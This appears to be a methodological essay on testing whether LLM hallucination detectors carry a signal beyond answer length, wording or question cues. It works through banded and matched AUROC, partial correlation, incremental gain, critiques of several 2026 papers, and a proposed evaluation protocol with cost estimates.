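Four controls can help test whether a detector has a signal that a word count lacks, which comparing their AUROCs does not show. A tester can correlate the detector's score with length among answers that have the same label, compute the AUROC within bands of similar length, match correct and incorrect answers by length, or check how much the detector adds to a model that already uses length.

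### Four controls on one example

The earlier example of 100 answers, in which the correctness function marks every long correct answer as wrong, shows how faulty labels affect the controls. One detector uses only length, giving long answers a higher score. The other ignores length and flags 80% of the truly incorrect answers and 20% of the truly correct ones, which gives it a true AUROC of 0.80. All the figures below use the faulty labels.

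| Measure | Detector that follows length | Detector that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC without a control | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with length, given the label | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| AUROC among short answers | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC among long answers | undefined | undefined |
| AUROC after matching by length | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gain over a length-only model | 0 | 0.11 |

All the controls show that the first detector relies on length. But AUROC can't be computed for the long band, because it has no answers labelled correct to compare with the incorrect ones. For the same reason, matching keeps only 20 correct and 20 incorrect short answers and discards the other 60 answers, including all the long ones. The AUROC of 0.80 therefore applies only to short answers.

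The controls give the correct value of 0.80 by discarding the part of the data with the errors, without repairing any labels. Suppose the correctness function labels only five of the 20 long correct answers as correct. The long band then contains both labels, so it has an AUROC, but a third of its 45 "incorrect" labels are wrong, and the good detector scores 0.70 there instead of 0.80. Within a band, these errors no longer raise the score of a detector that follows length, but they still pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Errors that depend on something else, such as rare words, can still favour one detector over another.

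The faulty labels also distort the other two controls. The second detector does not use length, but its scores have a correlation of −0.22 with length because many long answers labelled incorrect are actually correct and get low scores. With correct labels, length alone would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the detector's gain over length would be 0.30. With the faulty labels, length alone has an AUROC of 0.81, which leaves less room for improvement.

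### Correlation given correctness

If wrong answers are longer and a detector picks out wrong answers, its score will correlate with length even if it doesn't respond to length. A tester can remove this effect with a partial correlation, which subtracts each label group's average from both the score and the length, then correlates what remains.

In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) applied this control to a score they call first-token confidence. The score is 1 − H/log 100, where H is the entropy of the 100 most likely candidates for the first meaningful token of an answer, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. It is near 1 when the model is certain how to begin. Like perplexity, it uses output probabilities rather than hidden states. Its average AUROC was 0.820 over two trivia datasets and three models, compared with 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers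 and measures how many agree in meaning.

| Dataset | Model | Correlation with length | Given correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Gabriel and Wang conclude that correctness largely explains the relationship between confidence and length. This holds for PopQA, but for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA, most of the correlation remains after controlling for correctness, which they list as a limitation. The prompt asked for as few words as possible and generation stopped at 32 tokens, so the result may not apply to longer answers. A curved relationship, such as high scores for both very short and very long answers, can also produce a partial correlation near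 zero.

This control measures how strongly the score correlates with length, but a tester usually wants to know how well the score predicts correctness with length held fixed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this if Pearson and rank correlations are treated as interchangeable. For Llama on TriviaQA, 64% of answers were correct and the AUROC was 0.794, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between confidence and correctness. The two length correlations in the table then imply a correlation of about −0.15 between length and correctness. Holding length fixed lowers the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.49 to about 0.47, equivalent to a drop of roughly one point of AUROC. The residual −0.18 therefore matters little here, because length predicts correctness poorly on these answers.

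### Length bands and matched samples

AUROC within length bands tests more directly whether a detector's signal is separate from length. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) used it in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* to check their Latent Critic, a small set of trained weights added to a model acting as an agent. The agent writes tool calls, which are structured commands such as a flight booking, and the Critic uses the model's internal states to flag details the user never supplied. A human annotator verified the test labels. The comparison detector is a separate language model of similar size, fine-tuned on the same examples, that reads only the text.

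| Length in characters | Share hallucinated | AUROC, Latent Critic | AUROC, text-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| Longest tenth (292 or more) | 65% | 0.865 | 0.803 |

The first four rows are quarters of the test set, divided by length. Longer calls contain hallucinations more often, but predicting them from a call's quarter alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Length therefore couldn't have produced values above 0.95, as the banded results confirm.

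The result for the longest tenth is less certain because it rests on 31 calls, about 20 hallucinated and 11 grounded. Each grounded call therefore accounts for an eleventh of the AUROC. The standard error is 0.080, so neither the drop from the other bands nor the lead over the text-reading model is clear. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh acknowledge that 31 calls are too few to show which detector is better at this length. The top quarter also covers a nearly fivefold range of lengths. This is a common weakness of bands with equal numbers of answers, because the few very long answers end up in one wide band.

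Some datasets can't be divided into length bands because nearly all the answers have the same length. Agnimo and colleagues used five bands on RAGTruth, but on LongWiki 99.45% of the valid answers from Llama-2-13B reached the 256-token limit. The uniform length is also a simpler explanation for the token count's chance-level result on LongWiki than the scoring rule discussed earlier, at least for that model.

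Matching produces a single AUROC instead of one for each band. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) uses matching to study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. Four models answered questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD, and the researchers matched hallucinated and other answers within bins of similar length. They then checked the match by using length alone as a detector. Its AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The highest value came from the smallest sample, 746 answers, where the sampling error is about 0.02, so it is compatible with a perfect match.

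Reporting the length-only AUROC after matching is an easy check that other researchers could adopt. The matched sample sizes, from 746 to 2,208, should appear next to the number of answers before matching, because a heavily reduced sample may no longer resemble what the model normally writes.

Banding and matching can give different results even with perfect labels. Suppose a detector ranks every incorrect answer above every correct one of the same length, but adds a large fixed amount to the score of every long answer. Its AUROC is 1 in both the short and long bands. In a matched sample with equal numbers of short and long answers, its AUROC is only 0.75, because every short incorrect answer scores below every long correct one. The within-band figure is the relevant one if the user can set a separate cut-off for each length, and the matched figure is the relevant one if a single cut-off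 must serve all lengths. *D-Score* mentions that deploying its score may require calibration by length.

### Adding the detector to length

The fourth control is to fit a model that predicts correctness from length, add the detector's score, and measure how much the AUROC rises. Wang and Li's gain of 0.015 on chest X-rays came from this kind of comparison, though they added several features at once.

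Gabriel and Wang used the same method for another purpose. They combined first-token confidence with agreement among sampled answers in a logistic regression, which raised the AUROC over confidence alone by an average of 0.021, with gains from 0.009 to 0.045. They infer that first-token confidence already captures most of what sampling provides, with less compute. Replacing agreement with answer length would turn their procedure into a length control.

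The result depends on how the first model treats length. If the risk of an error falls and then rises as answers get longer, a model with only a linear term for length can't capture this, and a detector that tracks length can appear to add new information. Length bands or a smooth curve avoid the problem. The tester should also fit the models on some answers and compute the AUROC on others, because an extra variable nearly always improves the fit on the data used to train the model.

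A real gain over length alone shows that the detector has information that length lacks, but not that the information concerns truth. A detector that detected the subject of a question could produce a large gain if the model were good at one subject and bad at another.

### When length carries real information

Removing the influence of length can also remove part of the detector's real signal. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the few-shot Mistral answers the judge labeled incorrect were longer and varied more in length than those it labeled correct. If a model writes more when it is uncertain, length reflects the same uncertainty that the detector is supposed to find.

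Suppose a model is uncertain about half of 100 answers. It gets 80% of the uncertain answers wrong and 20% of the rest. It also writes a long answer 80% of the time when it is uncertain and 20% of the time otherwise. Length has no other connection with correctness. A detector that measures the model's uncertainty perfectly, without access to length, then has an AUROC of 0.80, while length alone has an AUROC of 0.68.

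The detector's AUROC is 0.72 within both the short and long bands, 0.08 lower than for all answers together. The detector never used length. Its AUROC fell because most long answers come from the unsure group and most short ones from the sure group, so splitting the answers by length also removed some of the variation in uncertainty. A tester might wrongly attribute the drop to the detector's use of length.

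It helps to run the fourth control in both directions. Adding the detector to length raises the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80, but adding length to the detector does not raise it, because length adds no information once the model's uncertainty is known. If adding length did raise the AUROC, the two would be measuring at least partly different things.

How strictly to control for length and other surface cues depends on the claim. Someone who wants to flag doubtful answers in one application can use length freely, and should ask whether the detector improves on length enough to be worth using. A claim that hidden states reveal the model's knowledge needs stricter controls. A claim that a detector will work in other settings also needs them, because the relationship between length and error reverses between datasets such as HaluEval and MedHallu.

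### Cues in the wording of answers

True and false answers can differ in wording as well as length, particularly if a model wrote the false ones on purpose. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much such differences contribute to published results. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and four of those methods on two of the datasets with 11 other models.

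They divide the datasets into two groups. In HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. In RAGTruth and HaluBench, according to the paper, the model answers freely and someone labels the answer afterwards. A text-only control estimates how far wording alone separates the two kinds of answer. Some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B are:

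| Dataset | Text-only control | INSIDE (EigenScore) | MIND | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Activation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
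| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

MIND needs no human labels. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a supervised probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu developed both DRIFT, a supervised probe that uses the changes in hidden states between layers, and activation variance, a probe trained on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers.

The paper concludes that label-free methods perform near chance on freely generated answers, that the two supervised probes reach 0.91 on HaluBench, and that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. The last claim is inconsistent with the table, where activation variance scores 0.78 on RAGTruth and PRISM scores 0.39. "Near chance" is also a harsh description of the 0.67 that MIND and several other methods reach on HaluBench.

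The text-only control has a more basic problem, which is that its printed formula cannot produce the reported AUROC of 0.98. The formula is the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, computed from weighted word counts, so it gives one number per pair of answers. An AUROC needs a number for each answer, and giving both answers in every pair the same number would produce exactly 0.5. The code may instead compare each answer with the reference. In that case, a correct answer identical to the reference gets a perfect score, and the control uses information that no detector has. A sounder control would train a classifier on the wording of individual answers and test it on different questions.

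It is also unclear whether the prompts with both answers come from the datasets or from Hussain and Kantarcioglu. They attribute the prompts to the datasets, and their diagram shows a prompt followed by one answer marked correct and one marked as a hallucination. But their table describes the datasets as pairs of answers, and a tester can use such a dataset without putting both answers in the same prompt. If they created this format, the leak affects their experiment but not earlier papers that showed the model one answer at a time. Differences in wording could still have inflated those papers' results, but that needs separate evidence.

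In one direct test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran DRIFT on HaluEval with freely generated answers, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This supports their argument, but the new answers needed new labels, and they don't explain how they obtained those labels. DRIFT's original result on HaluEval also appears as 0.91 in one appendix and 0.64 in the table of transfer results.

Mismatched labels may also explain why so many methods failed on RAGTruth, where Agnimo and colleagues reached 0.69 by counting tokens. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* describes the RAGTruth responses as fixed texts from several source models. The expert labels apply only to those texts, not to new answers from Llama-3.3-70B. If Llama was given the stored responses, the test did not involve free generation by the tested model. If it generated new ones and the tester kept the old labels, any detector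 would score near chance.

HaluBench raises the same question. The paper lists one balance of 250 good and 250 bad answers, although twelve models answering freely would make different numbers of mistakes. The probes therefore probably read stored answers there too. An AUROC of 0.91 is well above the control's 0.77, but the paper doesn't report how well answer length performs, so length could account for part of the difference. (A diagram in the paper gives the control's value on freely generated answers as about 0.50, which doesn't match the 0.77.)

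INSIDE's results are weak evidence about EigenScore until someone resolves a contradiction in the paper's account of how answers were generated. The reported AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, on four of six datasets. With 500 answers, chance alone should move a useless detector's AUROC by about 0.03 in either direction, so four values that all round to 0.50 are unlikely. A constant score would produce them. According to the reproducibility appendix, all generation used a temperature of zero, which makes a model give the same answer each time and would leave EigenScore nothing to measure. But this doesn't explain the 0.59 and 0.55 on the other two datasets, and the paper's description of other methods mentions ten varied samples.

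The transfer test in *PARALLAX*, which trains DRIFT on one dataset and tests it on the others, is worth adopting. A probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there and between 0.48 and 0.60 elsewhere, and one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, worse than chance. These scores are roughly what we would expect from probes that had learned the style or length of one dataset's wrong answers, since a general sign of error should transfer better.

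### Cues in the question

A detector can also do well by recognising which questions are hard. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied probes that use the model's hidden state before it answers to predict whether the answer will be wrong. The hidden state contains information about the question, which any competent reader could extract, and about whether this particular model knows the answer.

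They describe three ways in which the question alone can predict the label:

- The dataset accepts only some of the right answers. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, another correct answer counts as a hallucination, and a probe can learn which types of question have incomplete references.
- The model is better at some subjects than others.
- The format affects the odds of a lucky guess, which are at least one half when a question offers two options.

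A detector can score well just by recognizing a question's subject. Suppose half the questions are about science and half are about history, and the model answers 80% of the science questions and 20% of the history questions correctly. Predicting errors from the subject alone then gives an AUROC of 0.80. A detector that flags all the history questions and no science questions would reach this score without distinguishing correct from incorrect answers within either subject.

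Seo and colleagues propose the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), an estimate of how well question information alone would perform. Subtracting it from the probe's full performance leaves the contribution of information about the model:

model-side contribution ≈ performance with both − performance with question information alone.

They measure the model-side contribution as what the probe adds beyond question information, which is the fourth length control with the question in place of length. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and question information alone has 0.80, the model-side contribution is 0.05. The two contributions can be added only if both are measured as gains over the chance AUROC of 0.5. Otherwise, two useless sources with AUROCs of 0.5 would add up to a perfect score of 1.

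The subtraction can also remove too much. If a model knows little history, a probe that accurately detects this lack of knowledge will overlap with a classifier that recognises history questions. The formula attributes all of the overlap to the question. A small remainder therefore provides little evidence of self-knowledge, but it does not show that the model has none.

Seo and colleagues conclude that existing detection methods depend heavily on such shortcuts, which do not carry over to new domains. The same problem could affect length baselines, since part of the length effect seems to come from the question.

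A tester who compares answers to the same question does not have to estimate this effect. If a model answers a question ten times and gets four right, the tester can check whether the detector scores the six wrong answers higher than the four right ones. The subject, format and difficulty are the same for all ten. This works for LogDet, effective rank and any other detector that scores a single answer. EigenScore and semantic entropy give one score to the whole set, so they cannot rank the answers within it.

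### A test protocol and its cost

The following procedure is for short factual questions and a model with about eight billion parameters. It uses 2,000 questions.

1. Generate one answer to label and ten samples for each question. Do this once with a prompt that asks for the shortest possible answer and once with a prompt that asks for a full sentence. Set the token limit high enough that few answers reach it, and record how many do.
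2. Label the answers with a judge from a different model family, keeping refusals as a third category. Have two people label 400 of them, drawn at random from the shorter and longer halves in equal numbers, and compare the judge's error rates in the two halves.
3. Use 500 questions to choose the detector's layer, direction and other settings. Then fix those settings and use the other 1,500 for every reported result.
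4. Report the detector's AUROC next to those of the length baselines, a classifier that reads only the question, and another that reads only the answer.
5. Divide the test answers into five length bands. Report the number of correct and incorrect answers in each band, the AUROC in each, and the average.
6. Fit models with length alone, the detector alone and both, and report the gain in each direction on answers not used for fitting. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions.
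7. For 300 questions, label all ten samples from one of the prompts and compare correct with incorrect answers to the same question. Skip this step for detectors that need several answers to produce one score.
8. Repeat the test with the same settings on a second dataset, preferably one where longer answers are not more often wrong.

With 1,500 test answers, of which 40% are correct, the sampling error of the AUROC is about 0.034 in each of the five bands and 0.015 for their average. A difference of 0.05 between two bands could therefore easily be due to chance. If the judge is wrong about 10% of the time, the human check can detect a difference in its error rate between short and long answers only if that difference is about six percentage points or more.

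If the AUROC doesn't fall within length bands, and the detector improves on predictions from length alone on both datasets, the detector has a signal that length doesn't supply. If the AUROC does fall within bands, but adding length to the detector doesn't improve its predictions, the detector's score and length may share a cause, as in the example of the unsure model. Comparing answers to the same question can then help show whether that cause lies in the question. These results are unreliable if the judge makes more mistakes on long answers, so the check in step 2 has to come first.

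Most of this takes little compute. The first dataset needs 44,000 generated answers. Gabriel and Wang generated 66,000 answers of up to 32 tokens each on a single A100 graphics processor, and ran an open 14-billion-parameter judge on the same hardware. Generating full sentences would take somewhat longer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report four to six hours for a full evaluation of an 8B model, and about six hours per dataset for EigenScore alone with a 70B model. The length bands and regressions run in seconds on an ordinary computer.

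The human labels take the most work. At half a minute per answer, two people who each label 400 answers need just under seven hours in total, and the second dataset doubles that. The results should also include the detector's running time. *OpenHalDet* reports this as Cost@N, the time to process N answers, divided into preparing the inputs, training and scoring.
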